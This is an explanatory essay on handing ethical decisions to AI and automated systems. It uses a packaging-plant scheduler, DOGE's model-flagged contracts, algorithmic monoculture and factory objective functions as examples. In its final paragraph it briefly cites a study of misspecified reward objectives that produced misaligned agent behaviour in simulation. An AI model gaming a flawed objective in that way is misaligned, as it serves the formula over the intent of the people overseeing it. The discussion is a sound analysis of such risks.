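# Delegating ethical decisions to AI systems: why the ethical questions multiply and why automated decisions leave some out

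## What it means to hand an ethical decision to a machine

Delegating an ethical decision to an AI system means giving it some power to decide the outcome of a task that affects what people are owed or how well they fare. Factories, hospitals, schools and welfare offices do this with software that ranges from fixed scoring formulas to language models (AI systems that are trained on text and can answer, reason and act through language). Many of these decisions do not seem like ethical decisions to the people who automate them. The subject is part of the ethics of technology and also involves law, economics and the study of work.

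Suppose a packaging plant uses software to fill its shifts. At 3 p.m. two machine operators call in sick, and the night line needs replacements by 10. Six people hold the right certificate. The scheduler rules out anyone whose rest period would fall below the legal minimum, calculates what each of the others would cost, and messages the cheapest two. One of them worked nights last week, and the other has a small child at home and a partner who is already on the night line.

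The message determines who sleeps, who earns the night premium and who runs a heavy machine at four in the morning while tired. A supervisor filling the shift by telephone would have heard some of these facts in the conversation and would have had to answer for ignoring them. The stakes for the six operators are the same whether a person or a machine picks the names, so the decision is an ethical one even though the plant calls it operations.

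### Competence and decision-making power

Competence is the ability to carry out a task or make a judgement. Decision-making power is the authority to put a decision into effect without someone else's approval. A system can easily have one without the other. The scheduler may find a cheap, legal roster faster than any supervisor and still have no power if a person must approve each message. A crude spreadsheet rule has complete power if nobody checks what it sends out. Evidence that a system makes fewer errors is therefore evidence only of competence. Justifying giving it power requires a further argument about who can stop a bad decision and who bears the consequences.

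People can hand a machine power over a decision by degrees. A scheduler that only informs shows the supervisor who is qualified and how many nights each person has worked, and the supervisor chooses. One that recommends puts two names at the top of the list for the supervisor to accept or change. One that acts unless stopped sends the messages at four o'clock unless the supervisor objects first. One that acts alone sends them at once, and the supervisor finds out from the roster or from a complaint. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a study of language models as gatekeepers, describes much the same range in current use, with models supporting, ranking, recommending and acting within human decisions.

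A job's official description does not determine which step a plant has reached. A supervisor who approves every recommendation unread has, in effect, let the scheduler act alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without further scrutiny, and warns that a person can keep nominal authority over a decision while losing any moral connection to its result. The paper suggests adding some friction to oversight, but notes that overseers who get too many approval requests may start approving by habit.

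*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes a similar point about everyday users, who often let a model's output replace their own reasoning when they ask about a job offer or a moral dilemma. It recommends finding out where delegation happens instead of assuming it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides one way to do this, a scale for rating conversations with chatbots. Delegation counts as "moderate" when, for example, a user asks what to do, typically three or more times in one conversation, and gets specific actions instead of help thinking the choice through. A scale for conversations would miss a supervisor who only clicks "approve". To detect that, a plant would have to record how often supervisors change the scheduler's recommendations. Even then, a low rate would be ambiguous, because the scheduler might usually be right.

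### Judgement and epistemic control

In *From delegation to moral abdication*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2026) proposes a finer classification for language models. It sorts uses of a model by what people ask of it, whereas other schemes sort by sector or abstract risk category. Its two measures are how much judgement the user delegates and how much epistemic control the user keeps, which is roughly the user's grasp of the knowledge behind an answer. Mühlhoff treats the prompt as a "delegation artifact", a record of how users have divided the thinking and evaluating between themselves and the system.

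Two teachers can use a model in ways that look almost identical on the screen but delegate different amounts of judgement. One has already marked an essay and asks the model to turn the notes into full sentences. This delegates little judgement, and the teacher can check each line against the notes. The other pastes in the essay and asks for a mark, which delegates the judgement itself, and keeps control only by reading the essay as well.

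Mühlhoff, who uses automated grading as one of two case studies, has also tested grading tools. In *Chatbots im Schulunterricht*, Mühlhoff and Henningsen (2024) found that the grades and comments from a German product, Fobizz, were often random. In *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?*, Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026) ran simulated student texts repeatedly through two more products, FelloFish and Edaira, without changing the criteria. Marks for the same text varied by up to 24 percentage points with FelloFish and 35 with Edaira. Edaira also gave 92.7 percent to a text that described how to build a good argument but did not make one.

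Critics, among them the founder of FelloFish, objected that ten invented texts are too few and that the tests included no teachers for comparison. Mühlhoff's *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (2026) concedes that the tests cannot show how often such failures occur in real classrooms or whether teachers are more consistent, only that the failures exist. That seems right. The figures are evidence against the competence of three products, but they do not bear directly on delegation, since a tool that gave the same mark every time would still have taken over the judgement.

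Mühlhoff's other case is contract termination in public administration. In one well-documented example from 2025, Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), used a language model to flag US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the prompts. Lavingia had instructed the model to flag whatever did not directly support patient care, without defining "core medical/benefits" or saying what made a consultant necessary. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth thousands. It flagged internet service for Veterans Affairs offices and the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, after extracting no details from the lift contract.

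Lavingia pointed out that other people would vet the list, and said that department staff later corrected errors in the contract values. On the ladder of power, then, the model only made recommendations. Mühlhoff's measures show what that description omits. The prompt left the model to determine what counts as care, and a reviewer could not see from the list which pages the model had never received. In a separate case about cancelled grants, the government argued that DOGE's exchange with ChatGPT had merely provided "context" for the decisions. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument because DOGE had selected the tool and written the prompt.

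Mühlhoff concludes that using a language model is defensible only as tool use, where a person controls the underlying knowledge, judges independently and can justify the decision. Anything less risks becoming "moral abdication". This standard is persuasive for marks and contracts but harder to apply to the plant scheduler. No supervisor can retrace how the software compared thousands of possible rosters, though a supervisor can know and defend the costs and limits it uses. Most industrial optimisation fails the standard if controlling the underlying knowledge requires retracing those comparisons. If knowing the costs and limits is enough, the moral responsibility falls on whoever set them.

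### Whose room to act grows

Mühlhoff's measures concern the person who delegates. The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), an independent body that advises the German parliament and government, also considers the people affected by the decision. Its opinion *Mensch und Maschine* (2023) examines whether a handover widens or narrows human authorship (a person's standing as the author of their own actions) and the possibilities for action. At the *Pressekonferenz* on its publication, the council's chair, Alena Buyx (2023), stressed the effect on people who are the subject of others' decisions. Judith Simon, who spoke for the working group, added that expanding some people's possibilities for action can reduce those of others, and that the gains should not come at the expense of disadvantaged groups in particular.

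Whether a scheduler passes this test can depend on details unrelated to its accuracy. If operators can see open shifts on their phones and bid for them, they gain a choice they did not have. If the software replaces a private conversation with the supervisor, and its form has no field for a reason, the supervisor gains an hour a day but the parent on the night line loses the only way to change the roster. The test gives no way to calculate how much of one person's gain would make up for another's loss. It is useful because anyone applying it has to consider the person who loses, whom a measure of efficiency would leave out.

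### Four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor asked what sort of thing people give this power to. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), in the magazine Philosophy Now, begins with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples include a digital watch that helps its owner be punctual and the robot jockeys that reduced the use of children in Qatar's camel races. A factory conveyor belt also qualifies, because its speed sets the pace at which people must work.

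Implicit ethical agents have safe conduct built in. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* gives the example of the blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food. An industrial equivalent is a press that stops when a hand breaks a beam of light. Explicit ethical agents hold general principles and adjust or interpret them to fit the situation. A scheduler would be an explicit ethical agent if it could apply a principle such as "share hardship fairly" differently to a new parent and to someone who had asked for extra nights.

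Full ethical agents make ethical judgements across a wide variety of situations and can often justify them. The industrial example is the human supervisor. Whether a machine could qualify depends on the definition. Robohub's short version requires only explicit moral judgements with justifications, which current language models produce on request. Moor's version also involves consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the models' fluency doesn't establish whether they have these. The German council took the demanding view. It listed eight abilities that practical reason needs, including empathy, the weighing of conflicting goods and an intuitive grasp of complicated circumstances, and held that they work only in combination. The council was writing in March 2023 about much weaker systems, so its list is more useful today as a set of things to check than as a finding about machines.

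Moor's kinds describe an agent's competence but not the power it is given. The plant's scheduler is an ethical impact agent with one implicit safeguard, the legal rest period, but the plant may still let it decide alone what a full ethical agent used to decide. This mismatch between competence and power is common in industry and does not require advanced AI.

### An old question and two claims

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should keep certain tasks for themselves even if computers could perform them. Moor, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), wanted the matter treated empirically, without "computerphilia" or "computerphobia". In a passage quoted in Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985*, he says that what matters is "how well computer decision making compares with human decision making". He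 set one fixed limit, that computers should never choose human values and goals. A later reply, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that nobody can keep to this limit because values are intertwined with computer decisions from the start. The scheduler supports this objection because, although nobody asked it to choose a value, it sorts by cost and so gives no weight to a worker's second week of night shifts.

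A 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found that, of 200 government uses of AI, 57 percent automated, streamlined or tailored services, and 45 percent supported decisions, sense-making or forecasting. Individuals also seem willing to hand decisions to AI. In experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt and Szech found that people facing a real moral decision passed it to an AI more often than to another person.

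One claim about handing ethical decisions to a machine is that it multiplies ethical questions. When an organisation gives a system a new ability and the power to use it, people have more of these questions to answer than when they made the same decisions case by case. We can test this on a single decision, such as filling tonight's shift, by listing the questions that affect how someone is treated and that no existing rule settles. We make one list for a supervisor who fills the shift by telephone and another for an automated scheduler. The scheduler's list could include how much overtime pay it is worth to spare someone another week of nights, whether an operator may learn why the scheduler messaged them, and who answers for an injury if nobody chose the injured person. If the scheduler's list is no longer than the supervisor's, the claim fails for that decision.

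It also fails if the extra entries are old questions in new words, and there is some reason to think they are, since the supervisor also traded money against sleep. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* treats the delegation of moral authority to artificial agents as a recurring structure, and traces its failures to human design choices and arrangements for accountability. On the other side, Moor holds in *What Is Computer Ethics?* that new capabilities create choices for which people often have no policy.

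The other claim is that automated decisions rarely account for everything that matters morally. The test for this claim compares pairs of cases that give the system identical inputs but differ in some feature that people who know the work agree is relevant, such as the child at home. A system with fixed rules must treat both cases the same, so if they call for different treatment, it has left something out. A system that does receive the feature can still go wrong by giving it the same weight in every case. Another night shift, for example, affects a healthy volunteer differently from a person recovering from surgery. The claim is harder to defend for language models than for schedulers, because an operator can tell a language model about the child.

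The claim that automated decisions rarely take in every ethical consideration is about frequency, so a handful of striking failures cannot establish it. It also needs Moor's comparison with human decision-makers. Supervisors forget things and favour their friends, and no human decision takes in everything either, so the claim alone is not an objection to automation in particular. It becomes a reason for caution where the system misses something the person it replaced would have noticed, or where it misses the same thing every night for every operator on the list.

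## Why new machine abilities raise new ethical questions

In an older factory, a system that detects a fire can only sound an alarm, and workers find their own way out. Trentesaux and Caillaud (2020), in *Ethical stakes of Industry 4.0*, consider a newer kind of factory, whose machines share data and act with some autonomy. Because its sensors show where each worker is, a supervision system could compare escape strategies and advise each person which way to go, keeping total casualties as low as possible. To do that, it may have to assign a cost or value to each serious injury or each worker.

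Suppose 40 people must escape a fire from a floor with one main staircase. If they all take the stairs, each has a 2 percent risk of serious injury, so the expected number of serious injuries is 0.8. If the system sends four of them down a corridor near the fire, each of those four has a 6 percent risk, but the stairs are less crowded and the risk for the other 36 falls to 1 percent. This plan lowers the expected number of serious injuries to 0.6 (0.24 plus 0.36), but it triples the risk for four people who did not volunteer.

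The dilemma arises only when the best plan overall exposes someone to more danger. Many fires would not pose it. If smoke has filled a stairwell, for example, telling everyone to avoid it lowers everybody's risk, so nobody has to weigh one worker's safety against another's. Managers face the dilemma only if their plant has a way to guide workers, which a bell alone does not provide. They face it even if they leave the guidance switched off, because they have then chosen the plan with more expected injuries.

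### Policy vacuums and Moor's law

James Moor offered a general explanation of such cases in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), where he called the lack of a suitable policy for a new choice a "policy vacuum". Applying a familiar moral theory often fails to fill the vacuum, because people do not yet agree on what kind of thing they are dealing with. In Moor's example, people had to decide whether a computer program was an idea that nobody can own, an expression that copyright covers or a process that a patent covers before they could say how the law should protect it. The guided escape raises a similar question. A voice in a headset that sends a worker down the corridor could count as advice, like a sign, or as an order, like a fire marshal's. What the plant owes a worker who obeys and gets burned depends partly on which it is.

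Moor thought computers would create many such gaps because people can make them perform any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps. As computers become more widely used in an activity, they can also change the questions people ask about it. At first, people asked how efficiently computers counted votes. In the 1984 US presidential election, television networks announced the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Moor thought the question had then become what makes an election fair.

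Moor's *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2005) proposes "Moor's law", which holds that ethical problems increase as technological revolutions increase their social impact. Brey's *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (2012) explains the reasoning. A technology begins with a few costly devices in an introduction stage, becomes cheaper and more standardized in a permeation stage, and is cheap and widespread in a power stage. Along the way it gains users, uses and types of device, and each addition creates situations in which an ethical problem can arise.

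Brey finds this compelling but adds a research and development stage at the start, before any applications exist. People can then reliably foresee only the problems that any version of the technology would have, as they foresaw radioactive waste from nuclear power. Any guided escape system has to track workers, so a plant can debate privacy before buying one, but it cannot know that early which workers the system will misdirect. David Sanford Horner doubts that forecasters can fill policy vacuums by anticipating them, because their information is imperfect and technologies take unexpected turns.

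The record since 2005 supports both Moor and Horner. Moor expected genetic technology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology to bring the next revolutions. Nanotechnology and neurotechnology have changed daily life less than people expected, while smartphones, social media and AI have changed it a great deal and drawn much of the ethical attention. This fits Moor's law, which is about social impact, but it also shows how hard it is to predict which technologies will have that impact. The same two decades brought the European Union's data protection rules, its AI Act and various methods for assessing technologies early. Moor's law describes how ethical questions arise, but it doesn't cover how fast people settle them, which also affects how many remain open at any time.

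### Inaction becomes a choice

Trentesaux and Caillaud ask whether merely sounding the alarm would still be ethical once the technology could help people escape. Maner's *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1999) gives a general reason to think that an ability can create a duty. Maner argues that people who design computers ought to adapt them for a user who is paralysed, and that this duty is so compelling because computers are easy to adapt. Nobody has a comparable duty to adapt bicycles, which are much harder to change.

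Germany's ethics commission on automated driving applied similar reasoning to a whole technology. *Neue Intelligenz, neue Ethik?* (Stubbe, Wessels and Zinke, 2019) reports the commission's position that automated driving is ethically required if it will drastically reduce road deaths, even though faulty AI will harm some people in individual cases. This duty depends on the forecast, and it is weaker if the expected reduction in deaths is small or uncertain.

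An organisation can also have a good reason not to use an ability. Sensors that could guide workers out of a fire also record their locations on every other day, and Trentesaux and Caillaud warn that others can use safety tracking for purposes its designers never intended. A plant might reasonably decide that the risk of a rare fire does not justify permanent tracking, but it would still have to make and defend that decision, which a plant with only a fire bell would not.

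### A reflex becomes a policy

If a forklift's brakes fail and the driver swerves left instead of right, few people would blame the driver, who had no time to think. Trentesaux and Caillaud's list of ethical stakes includes a similar case without a driver, in which a defective automated vehicle that cannot stop in front of an operator does its best to avoid them. An engineer has to specify months in advance what "its best" means. The engineer has time to consider that the only free path might lead into a loaded rack that could fall on someone else, and so cannot use the driver's excuse. But the engineer cannot see what the driver could, such as whether anyone was standing behind the rack.

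The German driving commission had to write policies that a human driver never has to state. According to Stubbe and colleagues, it held that a vehicle should damage property rather than injure a person, and that age, sex and similar characteristics must play no part in the vehicle's choices.

Organisations can also set a policy without noticing. Moor compared programming to building a house, where the plans never cover everything and the builder decides the rest. The programmers of a flight-booking service have to choose the order in which to list airlines, and American Airlines' SABRE system sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available. Before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators trained on a simulator that could produce malfunctions that caused one another but not independent malfunctions at the same time, which is what they faced in the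 accident. Someone had decided which emergencies the operators should be ready for, perhaps without realising it.

### One policy in many places

A policy written as software is very easy to copy. Suppose a manufacturer and its backup supplier each use a system with a 1 in 100 chance of missing a certain defect. Both miss it 1 time in 10,000 if the systems fail independently, but 1 time in 100 if they are copies that fail in the same cases. Neither company would notice the difference by testing its own system, because each system's error rate is 1 in 100 either way.

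Researchers call the use of one algorithm across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they showed that welfare can fall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has. For example, if firms share a ranking of job applicants that places a good candidate too low, they all undervalue the same person. With separate rankings, even slightly worse ones, another firm might catch the mistake.

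Buying from different vendors may not restore that chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed one third of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A second model therefore becomes less useful as a check on the first as models improve.

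*When Shippers Become Algorithms* studies the problem in freight, with language models choosing carriers in a market whose prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. At first, the models agreed on carriers as strongly as earlier theory predicts. Whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not the mix of models. This is fairly good news for a logistics firm, which may be able to change how a market works even if every available model has similar preferences.

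In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against the common fear that a shared algorithm will shut certain people out of work altogether. Cathy O'Neil describes how one firm after another rejected an applicant, Kyle Behm, using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one under any system. They imagine two firms that hire one person each, in turn, from three candidates. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate, C, comes last and misses out in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and C misses out in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, C's risk of going without a job is one third either way.

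Hedden and Raghavan recognise that real algorithms are not random rankings. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group, while using a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, only the mixture can exclude a whole group, through an unlucky combination of rankings. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) adds that correlation between rankings makes outcomes more efficient overall but can increase inequality when it is stronger for one group than for another. Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to a different objection, that using a single algorithm loses the knowledge that several would pool and tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate. Combining the algorithms into one could solve this, though they doubt that it is practical.

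Their argument about fixed numbers applies only partly to the packaging plant's night shift. Two operators lose sleep at each call-out, whoever chooses them, but twelve call-outs make 24 extra shifts, an average of four for each of the six operators. A scheduler that always messages the cheapest two could give all 24 to the same pair, as long as their rest periods stay legal. A supervisor would probably spread the shifts more widely, if only because the same two people would start refusing calls. However, the plant only has to correct the scheduler once, by making it count recent nights, which takes less time than correcting twenty supervisors.

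### New roles and relations

Automation puts people in situations that did not exist before. In a factory with "intelligent" equipment, the technician who services a machine can also access the data its sensors store. Trentesaux and Caillaud list among their ethical stakes that technicians should never spy on this data, a rule that was unnecessary when machines stored none.

Supervisors also acquire new duties. For example, they may have to decide whether to let a novice work with an autonomous cobot, a robot that shares a workspace with people. Supervisors have always decided whom to pair with a beginner, but they could ask an experienced colleague to be patient and expect that person to understand. With a cobot, they have to judge how a machine that learns will react to someone who makes unusual mistakes, and they may have little evidence to base that judgment on.

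These relations can extend far beyond the factory. Trentesaux and Caillaud imagine a researcher who publishes an AI method that someone else builds into a robot, which then kills a person. They expect responsibility to become less clear as more people help design, run and maintain such systems, so in some cases it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible for a harm.

### Safeguards with questions of their own

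One obvious response is to add protections, which also need rules. Trentesaux and Caillaud suggest that each production machine could shut itself down when it calculates that a decision would harm someone. Someone at the plant must then decide how likely the harm must be before the machine stops, and consider what else depends on the machine. Stopping a ventilation fan to protect a technician's hand, for example, may endanger everyone breathing the air. Another suggestion is that a monitoring system should never overload a supervisor with requests or ask for a reaction without making sure that the supervisor understands the situation. In an emergency, these aims can conflict with the need to act in time.

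Trentesaux and Caillaud say that too much attention to ethics may create ethical problems, because a system that handles more of the ethical work leaves less of it to people. That risk is real, but it does not make safeguards self-defeating. For example, a light beam that stops a press when a hand crosses it raises the question of who may switch it off for repairs. A lock and a short written procedure can settle that question well enough, and it is a much smaller problem than crushed hands. A safeguard makes things worse only when the questions it raises are about as serious as the one it settles.

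### New questions or old ones made visible

If delegation only brings old problems to light, it does not multiply them. Philosophers debated a similar point for years when they asked whether computer ethics was unique. Maner defended the strong view that computing creates some entirely new ethical issues. He counted an issue as new only if it essentially involved computers, depended on some unique property of them, and would not have arisen without them. He also required that there be no good analogy with another machine that would let people transfer their moral intuitions.

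One of Maner's examples is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that broke down on September 19, 1989. It stored the number of days since the start of 1900 in a space that could hold no number above 32,767, and the count reached 32,768 that day. When a car's mileage counter runs out of digits and returns to zero, the brakes still work. This difference seems to concern how the failure spread more than what anyone owed the patients, because a hospital has to keep its equipment working whether or not it is digital.

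Johnson (1999) takes a middle position in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, arguing that computer-ethical issues are "new species of traditional moral issues". They always involve familiar matters such as harm, privacy and responsibility, but technology changes what an action consists of. When a business automates, for example, employees create records of their activities just by doing routine tasks. Before automation, a company could have filmed every movement, but at great cost. Johnson also points out that people fill policy vacuums. Early computer users had no rules on who could read stored files or own software, but laws and customs later supplied them.

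In *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2002) find none of Maner's cases uncontroversially unique. They also criticise Johnson's metaphor of a new species as unclear, because a new species may differ slightly or enormously from its ancestors. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) holds that most ethical questions about AI stay within conventional moral discourse, since they concern the ethics of the people who design and use AI. Lu expects new kinds of question about the nature of ethics only if AI systems come to have an ethics of their own.

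The claim that delegation multiplies ethical questions can hold without new moral principles, because it requires only more decisions that someone must make and that no existing rule settles. Weighing one life against another is an ancient problem, but knowing the old principles does not settle whether a packaging plant may use headsets to direct four particular workers towards a fire in order to spare others. The plant could not have faced that question before it had the headsets.

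Other entries on the scheduler's list look like old questions made visible. The supervisor with the telephone was already trading overtime pay against sleep, without writing down a rate. Moor noted that computers can "make the invisible visible", and Brey (2000) proposed that computer ethics should uncover the values embedded in systems. Putting a figure on a night's sleep is uncomfortable, but operators can dispute a figure more easily than an unwritten habit. Calling this a new ethical problem would exaggerate the effect of delegation. Some worries may also disappear with time, as did the fear, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, that trains were too fast for souls.

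### Questions that delegation settles

Delegation can also remove ethical questions. If a scheduling system applies one rule to everyone, operators no longer have to wonder whether the supervisor calls friends last. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm's ranking. An auditor can run the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the scores, which is impossible with a manager who remembers the first application.

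The best-known evidence for this view concerns bail in New York City, where judges decide whether arrested people wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. Nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released, a problem the researchers addressed partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who handled similar cases. In their simulation, the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

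The data came from arrests between 2008 and 2013, before New York restricted cash bail, and the study simulated decisions instead of making them. Later work has mostly supported its conclusions about judges. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Rambachan estimated that at least a fifth of New York City judges made systematic errors predicting defendants' behaviour. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better in both accuracy and fairness. Some judges evidently noticed things that the algorithm missed.

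These results are strong evidence that delegation can reduce arbitrary differences in treatment. But both headline figures come from the same predictions, and the algorithm cannot determine which to aim for. Someone has to decide how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify jailing an unconvicted person for a night. Judges answered that question differently from one courtroom to the next, usually without stating their answer. A city that adopted the algorithm would have to choose one answer for everybody. A defendant's treatment would then no longer depend on the luck of which judge heard the case, but the city would have to settle who had the right to choose that answer.

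### What incident counts can show

People who think AI's ethical problems are growing often cite counts of incidents. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reported 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4 percent more than in 2023, based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Such counts show that certain harms happen, and they help engineers avoid repeating them. They are weaker evidence that the problems are growing, because journalists may report more cases as interest in AI rises. Even if incidents are increasing, use may be growing faster, in which case the rate of harm is falling.

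Incident counts are an even weaker measure of ethical questions. A thousand frauds using the same cloned voice count as a thousand incidents but raise roughly the same question. A scheduler that gives every extra night shift to the same two operators may never appear in an incident database, because it breaks no law and nobody reports it. A plant could better judge whether delegation has raised more ethical questions by recording each time someone has to write a rule that the old arrangement didn't need, and each time a rule prevents a dispute that used to occur.

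## How a factory decision becomes an objective, and what is left out

Before software can schedule a day's production, someone has to express in numbers what makes one schedule better than another. They choose what to measure and set limits that no schedule may break. They then write an objective function, a formula that scores each schedule, and set its weights, which determine how much each factor counts relative to the others. Finally, they run an optimiser, a program that searches for the schedule with the lowest or highest score, depending on the formula. Something that matters morally can be left out at any of these steps, often without anyone deciding to ignore it.

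Suppose a plant that moulds plastic parts has three possible plans for tomorrow. Each plan has a lateness cost, which is what the plant would owe its customers in penalties, and a worker strain score, which rates how hard the plan is on the crew. One order is tubing for a hospital, whose contract includes no penalty for lateness, so delaying it costs the plant nothing.

| Plan | Lateness cost | Worker strain | Delay to hospital order |
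|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,000 | 9 | 12 hours |
| B | €1,400 | 4 | 12 hours |
| C | €2,200 | 5 | none |

A is the cheapest plan and B is the easiest on the crew, but only C delivers the tubing on time.

### Choosing what to measure

The plant already tracks lateness because it has to pay the penalties. To measure strain, it would have to question workers or give them sensors to wear. If it does neither, the only visible difference between A and B is that B costs 400 euros more, and no later step can correct this. Adding up everyone's strain would also lose information, because a total of 9 could mean that nine people have a slightly harder day or that one person has a very bad one.

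*Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler for a factory that makes car parts such as doors and hoods. The scheduler uses questionnaires to find out which jobs workers prefer. Wearable sensors supply a "resilience" score, which is higher when a job strains the worker less. The scheduler also considers experience, availability and medical fitness. The paper cites a review that found scheduling models often overlook autonomy and social interaction, and its own model includes neither.

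Data can also be a poor record of the people it describes. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) gives illustrative cases. In one, a company rates its suppliers using data from a system installed five years ago, although its products last 20 to 25 years. Records of older suppliers remain in scattered spreadsheets, so the ratings favour newer suppliers. In another, a system that checks workers' movements was trained only on recordings of men and often flags women's correct work as wrong.

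Deleting a factor does not always remove its influence. In another of their cases, a company removes gender from the data it uses to rate workers but keeps the shift each person works. Women at the company tend to prefer day shifts because they care for relatives, so the shift still partly reveals a worker's gender.

### Setting hard limits

A hard limit rules out a plan no matter how good it is in other ways. The car-parts scheduler never assigns workers to a job they are not medically cleared to do, even if doing so would raise output. If there are too few cleared workers, the software leaves places empty and a human planner has to change the shifts.

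Another of its limits is that every urgent batch must finish before any ordinary batch starts. As written, the rule covers all production lines at once, so a line that cannot make anything urgent would stand idle until the others had finished their urgent batches. The rule does not account for how this delay affects customers waiting for ordinary batches.

At the moulding plant, a strain limit of 5 rules out A, and B then beats C on lateness. A limit of 4 leaves only B, and a limit of 3 leaves no plan. Forbidding any delay to the hospital leaves only C. If the plant combines that rule with a strain limit of 4, no plan qualifies, and someone has to decide which of the two to relax.

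Limits also leave out differences between the plans that meet them. Under a strain limit of 5, a plan with strain 5 that costs 1,399 euros would rank above a plan with strain 1 that costs 1,400 euros.

### Writing the objective

If the plant minimises only lateness, the optimiser selects A. It would still select A if the strain were 90 instead of 9, because strain is not in the formula.

The car-parts scheduler uses one formula for production and another for staffing. The production formula combines the time until the last batch is finished with the total time that batches run late. It has no penalty for finishing early. Experts who reviewed the schedules noticed that lines often completed parts well before anyone needed them, which can add storage costs.

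The staffing formula includes a fairness score. For each worker, the software averages how much they like their assigned jobs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates the variance of these averages, multiplies it by four and subtracts the result from 1. If two workers average 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16 and the schedule scores 0.36. If both average 0.1, the schedule scores the maximum of 1, even though both workers dislike their jobs.

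A separate term for preference can counteract this, but two of the four settings the researchers tested give it no weight. The fairness score also leaves out anyone who received no work. It does not measure strain, though one of the researchers' original concerns was that some workers got more than their share of heavy jobs.

An objective can also exclude people. In *Beyond Algorithmic Fairness*, a guide to ethical optimisation, Santa González, Piansky and colleagues (2024) find ethical choices in collecting data, building the model, interpreting the results and making recommendations. One of their cases is a network in rural Wisconsin through which small farmers from minority communities share refrigerated storage and transport. A model that only minimises cost could leave out the smallest farms, whose costs are higher. The guide suggests setting a limit on cost and optimising for economic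 efficiency, social equity and environmental sustainability. The network would still reject plans it could not afford, but it would not automatically choose the cheapest one.

According to the guide, the kind of variable also matters. A model that can only include or exclude each farm cannot assign a small farm half a truckload.

The guide's other case is a power grid whose lines can start wildfires. Utilities sometimes switch off lines in dangerous weather, and a model can help them choose which. A model that minimises the total power customers lose will rank cutting 100 megawatt-hours from one poor town above cutting 110 spread across five towns. The guide warns that such totals can fail to account for marginalised communities, which outages affect disproportionately.

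A fairness policy may not specify the formula either. The Biden administration's Justice40 initiative aimed to direct 40 percent of the benefits of federally funded climate infrastructure to vulnerable communities. Modellers still had to decide whether to measure those benefits by the money spent in the communities or by the outages avoided there.

### Fixing the weights

Once the moulding plant adds strain and hospital delays to its objective, it has to put a price on each.

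| What the objective counts | A | B | C | Selected plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness only | €1,000 | €1,400 | €2,200 | A |
| Lateness, plus €100 per strain point | €1,900 | €1,800 | €2,700 | B |
| Both of these, plus €100 per hour of hospital delay | €3,100 | €3,000 | €2,700 | C |

B costs 400 euros more than A in lateness but saves 5 points of strain, so it ranks above A once a point is priced above 80 euros. With strain at 100 euros a point, C costs 900 euros more than B but saves the hospital 12 hours of delay, so it ranks above B once an hour of that delay is priced above 75 euros.

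The choice between A and B depends only on whether a strain point is worth more than 80 euros, not on its exact value. Simulations also suggest that some wrong weights do little harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of faulty objectives, distinguishes wrong weights from objectives that measure the wrong thing or cover too narrow an area. In its traffic simulation, too low a penalty for acceleration did not produce misaligned behaviour, but too low a penalty for lane changes did.

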